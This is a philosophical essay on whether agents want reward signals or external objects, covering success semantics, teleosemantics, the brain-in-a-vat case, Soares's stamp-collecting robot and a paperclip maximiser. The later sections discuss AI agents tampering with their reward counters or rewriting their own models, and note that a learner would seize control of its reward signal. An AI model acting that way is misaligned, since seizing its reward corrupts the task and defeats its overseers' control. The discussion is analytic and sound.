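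If Pober is right, this excuse fails. The prediction is the desire, so the addict's desire has a strength of 10, and the error in the prediction is just more desire. He concludes only that we would need some other reason to excuse addicts, not that they are fully to blame.

The review of their book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that perhaps we go easier on addicts because their desire is strong enough to overwhelm their self-control, whereas the football fan can't have wanted to see the match that badly and must have made little effort to resist. This explanation works equally well for both versions of the theory. The reviewer also doubts that an addict's cravings are out of proportion to the desire, since any strong desire takes up more attention when it goes unsatisfied.

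Arpaly and Schroeder also suggested that addicts act largely from habit. The reviewer replies that the best way to stop someone's tic is to point it out, while addicts are often well aware of what they are doing. The reviewer adds that we don't usually excuse cruelty because it has become a habit.

The neuroscience is disputed. The findings about addiction come from Berridge and Robinson, who attribute them to incentive salience and don't think these circuits calculate expected and received reward. Pober acknowledges that he is translating their results into a different theory. It would be rash to use that translation to decide how much blame anyone deserves.

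### Whether the science of choice needs desires

Both versions of the theory need the brain to have a reward system that works roughly as described. Pober notes doubts about whether the circuits Schroeder picked out compute reward, but says that, as far as he knows, nobody has challenged the idea that the brain processes and predicts reward values. That seems too confident, given the dispute over backward-looking learning and Hayden and Niv's case against stored values. Katz had already pointed out that dopamine also signals novelty and uncertainty, and that about 14 per cent of the dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to unpleasant events such as pain. The theory therefore has to pick out the signals that carry reward, because if everything that drives a dopamine signal counted as an object of desire, animals would desire things like pain.

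In *From desire to subjective value*, Hartner (2014) makes the more basic objection that neuroeconomists explain choices without mentioning desires. They use subjective value, which they define as the average firing rate of particular groups of neurons whose activity predicts what an agent will choose. His evidence includes recordings by Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad from the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between juices. Some neurons fired according to the value of a juice on offer, largely regardless of which other juice was available. The researchers got the idea of looking for such neurons from economics, not from the everyday notion of desire.

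Hartner argues against identifying desire with subjective value, because every option has some subjective value, including the ones the monkey turns down. If subjective value were desire, a monkey that chose grapes over raisins would have desired both, so desire wouldn't explain its choice. Identifying desire with the economist's utility doesn't help, because people don't always choose as their utilities predict. Adding exceptions to the everyday concept of desire until it fitted the data would turn it into a different concept.

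Hartner's point about the raisins isn't convincing. People already think of some desires as stronger than others, and "it wanted the grapes more" explains the choice about as well as "the grapes had a higher subjective value". He also says he is arguing only that desires have no role in this science, not that they don't exist. If he is right about that, it weakens the triggering argument as much as the reward theory, because a science that doesn't use the idea of wanting can't show that reward signals are all we want.

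Schroeder has since defended the use of brain evidence in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection. He proposes tracing the causes of a movement backwards through the brain and asking which theories of action fit those causes. His target is T. M. Scanlon's view that judgements about reasons cause all our intentional actions. If the events that start a movement also cause pleasure, drive learning and occur in rats, they are hard to see as judgements about reasons. Schroeder advances this argument tentatively, but it doesn't require every ordinary concept to match a brain region.

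In *What desires are, and are not*, Goldman (2017) thinks that no such match is needed. He argues that the reward theory gives neither necessary nor sufficient conditions for desire, and he replaces it with a cluster of criteria. Anything that meets them all is a clear case of desire, but no single criterion is essential. On such an account, Ruth's desire for her friend's recovery is a clear case, while it is doubtful at best that a creature that learns but never moves or feels has desires. It would also be a mistake to try to determine what somebody wants from a single quantity in the brain.

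Others have gone back to explaining desire by pleasure. The blog post *Pleasure and Desire* takes this approach and argues that theories explaining pleasure by desire are mistaken. When you enjoy finishing a tedious job, you rarely want the job to continue or another one to begin, so the enjoyment can't just be a desire for more of the same. The post still describes a desire as a representation of an action or outcome, so pleasure can help explain desire without being what everyone wants.

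## Real and imitation cherries, and what fixes the object of a desire

On Schroeder's theory, Ruth wants whatever she represents, which leaves open how a state of her brain comes to represent one thing rather than another. Suppose she wants a cherry and eats one. Light from the cherry reaches her eyes, its juice acts on her tongue, she tastes it, and neurons in her reward system fire. These events normally occur together, so watching her eat doesn't show which of them she wanted.

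According to the third step of the triggering argument, she wants the firing, and everything before it is a means. According to common sense, she wants the cherry. Someone could also stop partway and say that she wants the taste. We can't choose the firing on the grounds that it comes last, because some of the connections between her neurons change slightly after it, and nobody thinks she ate the cherry in order to change them.

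Philosophers call this the distality problem and mostly discuss it for perception and belief. *Problems of representation II* (Ryder, 2009) illustrates it with a car's petrol gauge. The needle's position depends on both the amount of petrol in the tank and the current in the wire leading to the gauge, so it carries information about both. We can say that the gauge shows the petrol because drivers use it for that, but this explanation doesn't work for the brain. The meaning of the drivers' own thoughts about petrol also needs explaining, and adding a reader inside the head would only raise the same question again.

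Jerry Fodor's solution was that a thought is about the thing it depends on by a law of nature. The thought that there are cherries nearby might come from a glimpse of red, a smell, a cherry stone on the carpet or a remark in any language the thinker understands. No finite list covers all the patterns of stimulation that could produce the thought, so Fodor held that a law connects it with cherries but no law connects it with the stimulation. Ryder notes that this doesn't work for simple, built-in perceptions, because a fairly fixed set of stimuli can trigger them.

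Looking at causes also helps less with desires, because the cause of a desire is often not its object. A lack of water causes thirst, but a thirsty person doesn't want a lack of water. It makes more sense to look at what a desire leads to or what ends it.

### Beliefs, desires and successful actions

In 1990, the philosopher J. T. Whyte developed an idea of Frank Ramsey's into a theory called success semantics. According to Shojaeenejad (2017), Whyte began *Success Semantics* by asking why it matters whether our beliefs are true, and answered that we get what we want when we act on true beliefs. He used this answer to explain what a belief is about. On his account, a belief is true in exactly those conditions that would guarantee the success of the actions it leads to.

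Suppose Ruth wants cherries, and a certain state of her brain makes her open the fridge. Opening it will get her cherries if there are some inside, so the state is a belief that there are cherries in the fridge. If there are none, the belief is false.

People usually act on many beliefs at once, so Whyte starts with whole sets of beliefs and looks for what the sets have in common. Shojaeenejad gives the example of a man who believes that the shop near his home is a bakery. When he wants bread, this belief combines with others about opening hours and prices, and he goes to the shop. When he wants a recipe for bread, it combines with the belief that a friend works there, and he phones the friend. The two plans succeed under different conditions, but both succeed only if the shop is a bakery, so that is what this belief is about.

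Whyte similarly defines the object of a desire as whatever would be sure to come about if the person acted on the desire and all the beliefs involved were true. On this definition, Ruth's desire is for cherries because acting on it gets her cherries when her beliefs are true.

These definitions are circular, since the first explains beliefs by what the person wants and the second explains desires by what the person believes. This matters because many pairs of belief and desire fit the same behaviour. When Ruth opens the fridge, she may want cherries and believe that they are inside, or she may want cold air on her face and believe that opening the fridge will provide it. A defender of the triggering argument can say that she wants reward signals and believes that opening the fridge will lead to them. In each case, she would get what she wants if her belief were true. Watching her for longer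 would rule out the desire for cold air, but not the desire for reward signals, because the defender can adjust the beliefs they attribute to her to fit whatever she does.

### What ends a desire and makes us repeat ourselves

Whyte tried to break the circle in 1991 by finding basic desires whose objects don't depend on beliefs. Bertrand Russell had proposed in 1921 that a desire is for whatever ends it. But a punch in the stomach can end your desire for an apple, even though you didn't want the punch. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, adds that a glass of sour milk can end a desire for food, and a lifetime of failure can end an ambition.

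In *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, Griffin (2015) credits Wittgenstein with first stating a seemingly overwhelming objection to Russell's theory of desire. Russell might have been expected to anticipate the objection because, as Griffin points out, he had earlier used much the same argument against William James.

Whyte therefore added a second condition. A basic desire is for an outcome if that outcome would

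1. make the desire go away, and
2. do so in a way that makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever led to the outcome, the next time it has the desire.

In Chandler's example, someone who wants chocolate finds some in the fridge. Getting it ends the desire and makes them more likely to try the fridge next time, so chocolate is what they wanted. Drinking sour milk can also end a desire, but nobody who has drunk it goes back for more, so sour milk isn't what they wanted.

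Whyte saw that this test still gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose Ruth wants to have some cherries, and someone slips a few into her handbag. She now has what she wanted but doesn't know it, so she keeps looking for cherries and learns nothing about how to get them.

Now suppose she wants to eat only genuine cherries, because she believes they are healthier, but a stallholder sells her imitations that taste the same. After eating them, she stops wanting cherries and becomes more likely to go back to the stall. The test wrongly implies that she got what she wanted.

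Ruth gets a cherry without the taste or the reward signal when one ends up in her handbag, but at the stall she gets the taste and the signal from an imitation. Whyte's test counts her desire as satisfied only in the second case, which helps a defender of the triggering argument. If imitation cherries satisfy the desire as well as real ones because they end the craving and bring Ruth back to the stall, then an electrode that did both would satisfy it equally well.

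### Wanting what a sharper observer would want

Whyte's solution was that a basic desire is for whatever would end and reinforce it in normal conditions. He couldn't define normal conditions as those in which people get what they want, because that would assume what he was trying to explain. He couldn't define them as the usual conditions either, since people may usually be mistaken. Ruth's desire wouldn't become a desire for imitations even if most of the cherries on sale were imitations.

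He proposed instead that the outcome must still end and reinforce the desire *however much the agent's perception improved*. If Ruth could perceive the cherries in her handbag, having them would end her search. If she could tell real cherries from imitations, the imitations would no longer satisfy her. This gives the right answer in both cases, and the object of her desire is again something outside her head.

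Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that this is circular too, because we can't decide what counts as an improvement in someone's perception without assuming something about what she wants. Whyte might reply that perception improves whenever someone becomes able to tell more things apart. But then we would have to consider what would satisfy Ruth if she could perceive subatomic particles, which surely has nothing to do with whether she wants cherries now. To count only the ability to tell cherries from imitations, we already have to know that her desire is about cherries.

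Better perception might also change what she wants. She might now be happy with cherries of almost any acidity, but with a more refined palate she might want only those of one particular acidity and find the rest disappointing. Her disappointment wouldn't show that she had never wanted the others.

Theories of perception that appeal to ideal conditions have the same problem. As Ryder points out, good light helps us recognise a tuba, but we need darkness to recognise stars. We can't say which conditions are ideal for a perception until we know what it is a perception of. Hattiangadi's objection therefore seems right, and it doesn't depend only on Whyte's wording.

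### Starting from tastes

Another response, proposed by Shojaeenejad, is to accept that the test picks out experiences and use it only for desires for experiences. He argues that Whyte chose the wrong examples of simple desires, and that the most basic ones are for things like a chocolate-like taste, not for chocolate. If Ruth wants only a cherry-like taste, the imitations give her what she wants, and the cherries in her handbag don't, because she hasn't tasted them. A later version of the proposal includes the motives involved in itches, hunger, thirst and pain.

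A taste can end a craving even if the person has no belief that they are having it. A baby or a vole can like the taste of cherries without thinking about tastes. An adult can also be wrong about what she craves. If Ruth thought she craved real cherries but found that imitations ended the craving just as well, she might reasonably conclude that she had wanted the taste all along.

This avoids Hattiangadi's objection, but it doesn't by itself answer the triggering argument, because the distality problem also arises inside the head. A taste and a burst of dopamine are both internal, and if the burst follows the taste, either might be what ends and reinforces the craving.

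The experiments give some reason to choose the taste. In the playback experiment, thirsty rats worked for a current that did not end their thirst. Drinking both ends thirst and encourages the rat to drink from the same place again. By Whyte's test, then, a thirsty rat wants something that drinking provides and the current does not. A defender can answer that drinking produces another reward signal that the electrodes missed. That is possible, but we would need evidence of such a signal.

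The research on dopamine also causes a problem for the test. If learning depends on prediction errors, someone who had eaten cherries every day for years would no longer learn anything from eating them, so she would fail the second condition and not count as wanting them. One could repair the test by asking what would have reinforced the behaviour when it was new, or what keeps it from fading now.

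### From tastes to fruit, and beyond

If the simplest desires are for experiences, success semantics has to explain how anyone comes to want anything else. Shojaeenejad builds the other desires in levels, each using the beliefs of the level below.

Suppose Ruth craves the taste of cherries, and another brain state combines with the craving to make her bite a small red thing. Biting it would satisfy the craving if it tasted of cherry, so the brain state represents it as tasting of cherry. That representation could be wrong, because the thing might be a cherry tomato or a painted stone. Now suppose another motive combines with representations like this one to make her gather small red things and keep them. When the representations are accurate, she ends up with a supply of things that taste of cherry, so the motive is a desire for such a supply. Further beliefs get their objects from their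 role in fulfilling motives like this, and further desires get theirs from those beliefs.

Ruth wants a lasting supply of fruit, which is not an experience, even though the explanation of how she can want it starts with one. The explanation also doesn't imply that she wants the fruit only for its taste. People learn to count with their fingers, but arithmetic isn't about fingers. Whether she wants fruit for its own sake depends on other things, such as whether she would still want it after learning that it would never taste of anything again.

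Chandler argues that Whyte cannot build up desires in this way. Suppose we know the object of one desire and want to work out the content of a belief that combines with it. If that belief never combines with any other desire, we can't use it to learn about other desires. If it does combine with others, then by Whyte's definition its content depends on what would make every one of those desires succeed, so we would already need to know their objects.

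Shojaeenejad's levels offer a way around this, because at each level we consider only the desires already explained. But this makes the beliefs at the lowest level rather vague. If we consider only Ruth's craving for a taste, her belief about the fridge is just that something in it tastes of cherry, which is also true of imitations.

The definitions also assume that people who act on true beliefs succeed. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) describes someone who correctly believes that he poured water into his flask but doesn't know it has a hole. He has no false belief about the water, but he still fails to quench his thirst. Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel suggest that people who act implicitly believe that nothing is in the way. González de Prado Salas points out that they base this on what someone who succeeds is in a position to know, so it doesn't show that someone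 who fails had a false belief. Shojaeenejad requires only that true beliefs make success more likely, an idea he takes from Bence Nanay, though González de Prado Salas thinks unforeseen obstacles are a problem for Nanay's version too.

Chandler points out that acting on true beliefs can bring about much more than the agent cares about. When Ruth buys cherries, she makes the greengrocer slightly richer and probably sets off some reward signals. If she wants whatever her successful actions bring about, she seems to want the greengrocer's profits and those signals too.

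But some successful actions don't lead to the signals that the triggering argument needs. Two of Whyte's examples are wanting to be cremated and wanting one's distant descendants to prosper. Someone who sets up a trust for her great-great-grandchildren will be dead when they benefit, so none of her neurons will respond to it. A defender of the argument can say that she really wants the comfort of thinking about their future. But then she has no reason to prefer a competent solicitor to an incompetent one who reassures her.

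### A brain in a vat

Building up from experiences has a strange consequence. Suppose surgeons put Ruth's brain in a vat of nutrients and connect it to a computer program. Whenever her brain sends the commands for reaching and biting, the program sends back the signals that real reaching and biting would have produced. The same commands lead to the same tastes, which end her cravings and reinforce her behaviour as before.

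According to the theory, her simplest representations would then be about the program, because features of the program would determine whether her commands led to the taste. When she seemed to see a small red thing that would taste of cherry, she would be right if the program was ready to supply that taste when she tried to bite, and wrong if it was going to supply the taste of a tomato. Her simplest desires would not change, because they were only for experiences.

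This is less absurd than it sounds, because a vole's perceptions probably don't include any view about what the world is ultimately made of. The vole needs to know which movements lead to food, and it can be wrong about that in a field or in a vat. But these simple states involve little of the outside world, since at this level "the cherry" just means whatever makes reaching and biting work.

Ruth needs to think about what causes her experiences to care whether cherries are genuine when imitations taste, look and feel exactly the same. For example, she might want this taste to come from something that grew on a tree, or from the same kind of thing that caused the taste last summer. She also needs to think about causes to care whether the liquid in her glass is water or a different chemical that she can't tell from water. Defenders of the theory suggest that such desires require her to represent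 causes, and whether different experiences have similar causes, but they have not explained how success semantics would give those representations their content.

That is a large gap, because the theory doesn't explain how Ruth can want her friend to be well, rather than want the experience of good news, which a machine might supply. The gap doesn't show that she can't, since people plainly think about causes they can't perceive, and any theory of the mind has to explain how.

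### What a desire evolved or was learned to do

Other theories identify a desire's object by the desire's history rather than by what would satisfy it now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that on these theories, what a state represents depends on the function of the systems that use or produce it. A thing's function is what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. A pineal gland too damaged to release melatonin still has the function of releasing it. Because things can fail to perform their functions, these theories allow for mistaken representations.

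Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains this with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which look up when they hear one call and run into trees when they hear another. Following Ruth Millikan, he distinguishes the producer of a call from its consumer, the monkey that responds. The first call means "eagle" because looking up is the right response to an eagle. It would still mean this if passing clouds set off most of the calls, because looking up at a cloud doesn't help a monkey. The response evolved because it helped when there was an eagle.

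Papineau looks at the specific job of each part of the body, so his theory does not imply that every desire is really for survival and reproduction. The heart's job is to pump blood, and it has done that job even if the lungs fail and the blood carries no oxygen. Likewise, his desire for water has the job of getting water into his body, and it has succeeded once he drinks, even if his stomach is not working and the water does him no good.

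Consider a craving for sweet fruit, since humans presumably didn't evolve a desire for cherries in particular. This craving helped our ancestors when it led them to eat sugar. On Papineau's approach, it is therefore a desire for something like eating sugary fruit. A sugarless imitation doesn't fulfil it, however satisfied the eater feels, and neither does an electrode that triggers reward signals. Those signals also have a function, since they help an animal learn where the fruit is. But our ancestors would have gone hungry if they had learned to seek the signals without the fruit.

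The handbag isn't a problem for this kind of theory either, because a state can achieve its end without anyone noticing. Papineau describes a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream that has dried up and happens to find a pool on the way. Its thirst achieves its end even though its belief about the stream was false. If Ruth has a desire whose end is to get her some cherries, that end is achieved once they are in her bag.

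Learning can also be a kind of selection, because it keeps behaviour that has worked. Chandler describes Fred Dretske's 1988 account of desire as similar to Whyte's test. If the object of someone's desire is fixed by what reinforced her behaviour in the past, then her first imitation cherry doesn't change what she wants, even if she can't tell it from a real one. But every real cherry she has eaten also had a taste. If the taste reinforced her behaviour, and an imitation would have worked just as well at the time, this history suggests that she wanted the taste. So evolution and learning can imply different objects for the same craving, and a theory that uses both needs a way to choose between them.

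An agent's history may also not be what fixes the objects of its desires. Philosophers have imagined Swampman, an exact copy of a living person who comes into existence by chance, with no history. On a purely historical theory, he has no desires, even as he walks to the fridge and eats the cherries. Shojaeenejad counts this against such theories, since success semantics gives Swampman the same desires as the person he resembles. It does seem odd to deny that Swampman is hungry, but it would be rash to reject a theory of actual animals mainly because of what it implies about an imaginary case.

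A diner who deliberately orders a sugar-free dessert presents a more ordinary difficulty. She wants the sweet taste without the sugar, and she gets it. A function theorist can say that her evolved craving goes unfulfilled while another, more considered desire is fulfilled. That seems right, but it means evolution doesn't determine what she wants on the whole.

Ryder proposes that a theory of content should not imply that people are usually radically mistaken about what their own thoughts are about. Without a convincing explanation of the error, such a theory is probably false or is about something other than content. Function theories and success semantics both allow for surprises, such as a craving that turns out to be for a taste. The third step of the triggering argument implies that nearly everyone is wrong about nearly everything they want, and its only explanation is that neurons fire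 between the cherry and the next choice. In a fuel gauge, the current in the wire likewise comes between the petrol and the needle, but the gauge still shows how much petrol is in the tank.

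## A stamp-collecting robot offered a higher stamp count

A petrol gauge shows how much petrol is in the tank but doesn't act on the reading. A machine that acts on its readings is more like an animal, so it is a better test of the second step of the triggering argument, that an agent wants whatever quantity its choice mechanism uses to select between options. In 2015 Nate Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, told a story about such a machine.

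Some philosophers come across a robot that collects trinkets. When they offer it a choice, it always takes the option that will leave it with the most stamps. It ignores dice, bottle caps and twigs unless it expects to trade them for stamps in the next turn or two, so the philosophers call it a stamp collector. Then they discover computers and work out that a program in the robot's head controls it. They can't understand the program, but they can tell that it builds its model of the world from only a few sensors.

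One of them decides that the robot can't be collecting stamps after all, because the stamps are outside its head and the program has access only to its model of them. Another agrees and suggests that it must really be maximising a stamp counter inside its head. Satisfied with this explanation, they stop asking how the robot works.

muflax had reasoned about the brain in much the same way. It seemed to contain only cells sending signals, so the signals had to be what the cells were optimising. Soares has two objections to this kind of reasoning, and he also describes an experiment that could settle whether the philosophers are right about the robot.

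### Access to the counter

Soares accuses the philosophers of the homunculus error, which is to imagine a little person inside the robot's head who looks at the readings and pulls the levers. That person could see the counter directly but could only guess about the stamps. The robot has no such person inside it. Its counter is a pattern in a piece of memory hardware called a register, and its program has no more direct access to that hardware than to the stamps.

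The robot's choice depends on what will happen next, so it has to predict both its future stamps and the future contents of its register, using the same model. It seems to have more direct access to the register, because the program can read the current count in a single step, whereas it learns about the stamps through sensors that can fail. But it can't read the register's future contents any more than it can look at stamps it hasn't got yet. If having to predict the stamps prevented the robot from pursuing them, having to predict the register would prevent it from pursuing a high count.

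The robot also doesn't need to have the stamps in its head to get more of them. If its model is fairly accurate and it takes the actions it predicts will bring stamps, it will tend to accumulate them. It may sometimes mistake a forgery for a stamp, but then it has failed to get what it was after, like Ruth with the imitation cherries.

### Explaining choosing by choosing

The philosophers' theory also explains less than it seems to. They wondered how the robot could choose outcomes with more stamps, and answered that it does so by choosing outcomes with a higher counter. But how does it choose those? Soares compares this to saying that a wall is red because it consists of tiny red atoms. To explain choosing, you have to describe steps that aren't themselves choices. He gives an explanation of this kind:

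1. The program uses data from its sensors to build a model of the world, which includes how many stamps the robot has.
2. It goes through the available actions and predicts how many stamps the robot would have after each one.
3. It outputs the action with the highest prediction.

A machine could also work the way the philosophers think the robot does. It would build the same model, but it would predict what number each action would leave in the register and output the action with the highest number. Soares grants that somebody could build this, but he considers the philosophers' theory more complicated, because the program has to predict both what will happen in the world and how that will affect one particular place in its memory.

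### One stamp or ten on the counter

The two programs usually behave identically, because each new stamp raises the counter by one. To tell them apart, someone has to offer the robot a higher count without any stamps. In the story, the robot can either get one stamp or have ten added to its counter. Suppose it starts with 5 stamps and its counter reads 5.

| Offer | Predicted stamps | Predicted counter |
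|---|---|---|
| One stamp | 6 | 6 |
| Ten added to the counter | 5 | 15 |

Soares's robot takes the stamp, as would any program that ranks actions by predicted stamps, since it would end up with 6 stamps instead of 5. A program that ranks actions by the predicted reading of its counter would take the higher count, since the counter would read 15 instead of 6.

The result shows what the robot wants only if the robot understands the offer. A counter-maximiser that didn't know it had a counter would also take the stamp. A stamp-maximiser that trusted its counter completely might take the higher count, because it expected to find ten new stamps. Olds's rats had already felt the current when they made their choices, but nobody has tampered with the robot's counter before, so its choice can show what it wanted before any tampering.

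The philosophers expect the robot to take the higher count. When it refuses, they conclude that not letting anyone tamper with its counter must give it more "stampyness" than ten stamps would. The robot then turns down an increase too large to write out, so they say that the stampyness of refusing must grow with the size of the offer. When it also refuses to have the counter set to its maximum, they introduce "micro-stampyness", which the robot gets at the instant of choosing, before anyone can interfere.

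The first of these replies is testable. If refusing to tamper is worth 12 to the robot, then one stamp without tampering comes to 5 + 1 + 12 = 18, which beats 5 + 10 = 15 for tampering alone. If the robot is then offered two stamps with tampering, that comes to 5 + 2 + 10 = 17, so it should still prefer one stamp without tampering. If it just wants stamps, it will take the two, because it would have 7 stamps instead of 6 (as long as a wrong count wouldn't cost it stamps later).

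The micro-stampyness theory is much worse. The philosophers can tell how much micro-stampyness an action has only by seeing whether the robot took it, so nothing the robot did could be evidence against the theory.

They could improve the theory by identifying micro-stampyness with the score that the program gives each action. If they then raised the score for picking up a twig while the robot was deciding, it would pick up the twig. But a robot with either program would do this, so the result would show only that scores cause choices, which nobody disputes, and not that the robot wanted high scores. Similarly, stimulating the amygdala made rats pursue one source of sugar and ignore another, although they wouldn't work for the stimulation alone.

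### The paperclip maximiser

Four years before Soares's story, a member of LessWrong had used a similar example, a paperclip maximiser, in reply to muflax's post *Why No Wireheading*. This imaginary AI lists its possible actions, uses its model of the world to calculate the expected number of paperclips from each, and takes the action with the highest number. The commenter asked whether it values paperclips or only *expected* paperclips, and suggested adding to its list the action of changing its own model so that the expected number becomes astronomically large.

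This is a harder test than the robot's because the offer is to raise the figure the agent uses to choose, not a separate counter. Suppose the agent expects 1,000 paperclips if it keeps working and 990 if it stops to rewrite its model. Under its current model, rewriting doesn't produce any paperclips, so it compares 1,000 with 990 and keeps working. An agent that cared about its future estimate would compare 1,000 with the astronomical figure and start rewriting.

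This is a serious problem for step 2. If "the quantity its choice mechanism selects by" is the estimate, step 2 is false, because the paperclip maximiser passes up a chance to raise its estimate. If the quantity is the thing being estimated, the agent wants paperclips, so step 3 doesn't follow.

muflax replied that it depends on how the agent works. It might be more like a thermostat and respond to its own readings. When it imagined setting the reading to an astronomical figure, it would get a huge positive response and go ahead. The commenter thought such an agent would have to be incredibly stupid, since it couldn't tell its imagination from reality. muflax answered that evolution does produce stupid designs, and that this one would have worked well enough on the savannah, where nobody knew any neuroscience.

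Neither of them was quite right. An agent can want a high reading without being confused. It could know that no paperclips would come of it and not care, just as someone with a migraine may take a painkiller knowing that it does nothing about the cause. Fairly good reasoning leads the learner that Cohen and colleagues described to seize control of its reward signal. So being clever doesn't guarantee that an agent will care about paperclips.

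### The part that picks and the part that rates

*Natural wireheadings formal request* describes a self-rewriting program that raises a similar puzzle. The program could add a dummy action with the maximum score, which would apparently satisfy the function that picks actions, but muflax felt it would be wrong to bypass the function that rates them.

The program would avoid this, though, because adding a dummy action is itself an action, so the rating function has to rate it first. Suppose the stamp collector could add the action "do nothing", with a score of a million. It predicts that if it did so, it would do nothing from then on and still have 5 stamps, so it rates the change 5. It rates getting another stamp 6, so the picking function picks the stamp. The million isn't part of the comparison, because the dummy action isn't on the list yet.

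The same goes for changing the rating function so that it gives every action a perfect score. The robot would then have no reason to prefer stamps to twigs, and it can foresee that it would end up with fewer stamps.

The picking function only finds the largest number in a list. It has no model of the world, so it can't represent a future with higher ratings, let alone prefer one. Thinking that it would like bigger numbers repeats the homunculus error.

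All this depends on the program using its present ratings to evaluate changes to itself. A program that used the ratings it would have *after* the change would add the dummy action at once. Someone could build either kind, and Hibbard has given formal examples of agents that choose not to delude themselves.

### Whether people are built like the robot

Soares made up the story, so the robot's choice of the stamp isn't evidence about any brain. But the philosophers argued that something that chooses using states inside its head *cannot* pursue anything outside it, and a single coherent counterexample refutes that. The robot's program is simple enough that a student could write it for a toy world with a few trinkets. Some people will deny that such a program wants anything, but they must then also deny that it wants a high stamp count.

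muflax accepted that agents like this are possible. What muflax doubted was that humans are among them, and the commenter gave two reasons for thinking that they are.

One argument was that an agent's own mind is a tiny part of the world, so most possible minds that want anything will want something outside themselves. muflax answered that evolution built human minds on reinforcement rather than drawing them at random from all possible minds, and that minds built on reinforcement should always wirehead if they can.

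The first half of that answer is right, and it defeats the argument from possible minds. The second half assumes what muflax needed to prove. An animal can acquire its tendencies through reinforcement, but they were arguing about whether it then wants the reinforcement or the things that came with it.

The commenter's other reason was that most people say they don't want to be wireheads, and what people believe about their desires presumably has some connection with what they desire. muflax distrusted these reports because they had noticed that their own intentions seemed to come from nowhere and that the reasons came afterwards. The clearest examples are split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. When one half starts an action, the other may confidently make up a reason for it.

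People do make up reasons for their actions, but this is a problem for both sides, because muflax's own case for wireheading began with introspection. If people can be wrong in thinking they did something for a friend, they can also be wrong in thinking they did it for the enjoyment.

Hibbard also introspected, but reached the opposite conclusion from muflax. He thinks he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because his motives concern the world as his model represents it. Using that model, he predicts that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his relationship with his wife, both of which he values now. This doesn't settle much, because someone who wanted only reward signals might also avoid the drug if they expected addiction to be miserable.

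muflax also thought that an agent which models the world and counts the paperclips in it would be much more complex and expensive than one that responds to its own readings. This seems to contradict Soares, who considered the counter theory the more complicated one. But they were comparing different things. A thermostat is simpler than a planner, as muflax said. Once an agent can plan, though, predicting its own signals as well is an additional task, as Soares said.

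Rats that stop pressing a lever for food that has become disgusting already have the complex part, which is the ability to represent a particular food and what leads to it. Humans plainly have it too. That removes much of muflax's reason for doubt, though simplicity is a weak guide to how evolution built a brain.

muflax was on firmer ground about what follows from being able to plan. The commenter had pointed out that people can tell paperclips from expected paperclips, or they couldn't have been having the discussion. muflax replied that they could also tell hundreds of fonts apart, and didn't expect fonts to be among the things they ultimately valued. To want paperclips, an agent has to be able to represent them, but it can represent them without wanting them.

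The answer may also differ from one desire to another. Another reply in *Why No Wireheading* grants that an imitation is good enough for some pleasures, such as the taste of good food, because "the semblance of pleasure is pleasure". But people also want knowledge, money, athletic ability and social skill, which give them the power to do things. Evolution has made people enjoy acquiring these, so a thorough enough wireheading procedure would make someone delight in their knowledge and charm while they remained ignorant and charmless. On this view, the same person can resemble the counter program in wanting only the pleasure of dinner and the stamp program in wanting to actually be able to swim.

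### Sacrifices redescribed as pleasure

Soares first thought of the robot during an argument with a friend. The friend insisted that he cared only about people close to him, yet he thought the privacy of internet users in general was very important. When Soares asked why, the friend admitted that he cared about the freedom of strangers, but quickly added that he cared only because it gave him a pleasant feeling.

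In Soares's second story, some philosophers study a group of humans. For the first few weeks, the humans eat good food, have sex and earn money to spend on pleasures later, so the philosophers conclude that the humans are pleasure-maximisers. When one human gives a lot of money to charity, the philosophers decide that giving it away must have been more pleasant than spending it would have been. Then a mother jumps in front of a car to save her child. This stuns the philosophers, until one suggests that the immediate "micro-pleasure" of choosing to jump must have outweighed everything else.

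The philosophers' theory is testable if they mean that people do whatever they expect to bring them the most pleasure later. The mother is a problem for that version but doesn't refute it. If she stays on the pavement, she can expect years of grief, and dying might be better than that even by the philosophers' measure.

A thought experiment from a later online discussion tests whether people are moved only by grief by taking the grief away. You must choose between two buttons. One makes a rabbit disappear and the other makes it disappear painfully, and both come with a pill that makes you forget what you did. Your feelings afterwards will be the same either way, so if you care only about those, you should be indifferent between the buttons, but probably few people would be.

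One person in *Natural wireheadings formal request* claimed they would shoot muflax, and suffer torture for it, to stop muflax pressing a button that would blow up the world after they were both dead. Neither would be alive to enjoy the world's survival. Such claims are easy to make on a forum, and muflax replied that a modest bribe would be enough.

muflax's own theory was that everything is about anticipating and achieving rewards, by which muflax meant enjoyable feelings of any kind. If getting something they had "wanted" didn't feel rewarding, they would assume that they had predicted badly or that someone had ripped them off. This sounds a little like the philosophers' excuses, but muflax added that they would then drop the activity and try something else. That makes the theory testable, because people shouldn't knowingly persist with things that feel less rewarding than the alternatives.

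Some people say they do. One reader of Soares's story had given up Christianity and was confused about still wanting to give to charity. They were pretty sure they would be happier if they gave half as much and spent the rest on visiting close friends in Guatemala, but they still didn't want to do that. In the discussion of muflax's post, someone offered nicotine addiction as an example of wanting to continue something without enjoying it. The donor may have misjudged what would make them happy, and the smoker may be escaping the discomfort of withdrawal. Even so, these are the right kinds of cases to examine, and a defender of the theory would have to show that one of these explanations is true.

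The micro-pleasure theory instead places the pleasure at the moment of choice, so what anyone feels afterwards doesn't matter. Katz credited the better pleasure theorists with something like this idea. One could test it by measuring pleasure separately from choice, for example by asking people how they feel or watching their faces. Berridge and Robinson's experiments on "wanting" and "liking" suggest that the theory might often fail.

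If the philosophers won't accept any such measure, their only evidence that the mother felt enough micro-pleasure is that she jumped. If she had stayed on the pavement, they would have said that staying gave her more. We can't use a theory that fits either result equally well to predict which mothers will jump, or to explain why they do.

As Joseph Butler argued in the eighteenth century, even if every choice came with a small burst of pleasure, people wouldn't necessarily choose for the sake of that pleasure. The mother may feel something like pleasure at the thought of her child being safe. But if she wanted only the pleasant thought, it would make more sense for her to shut her eyes and imagine that the car had stopped.

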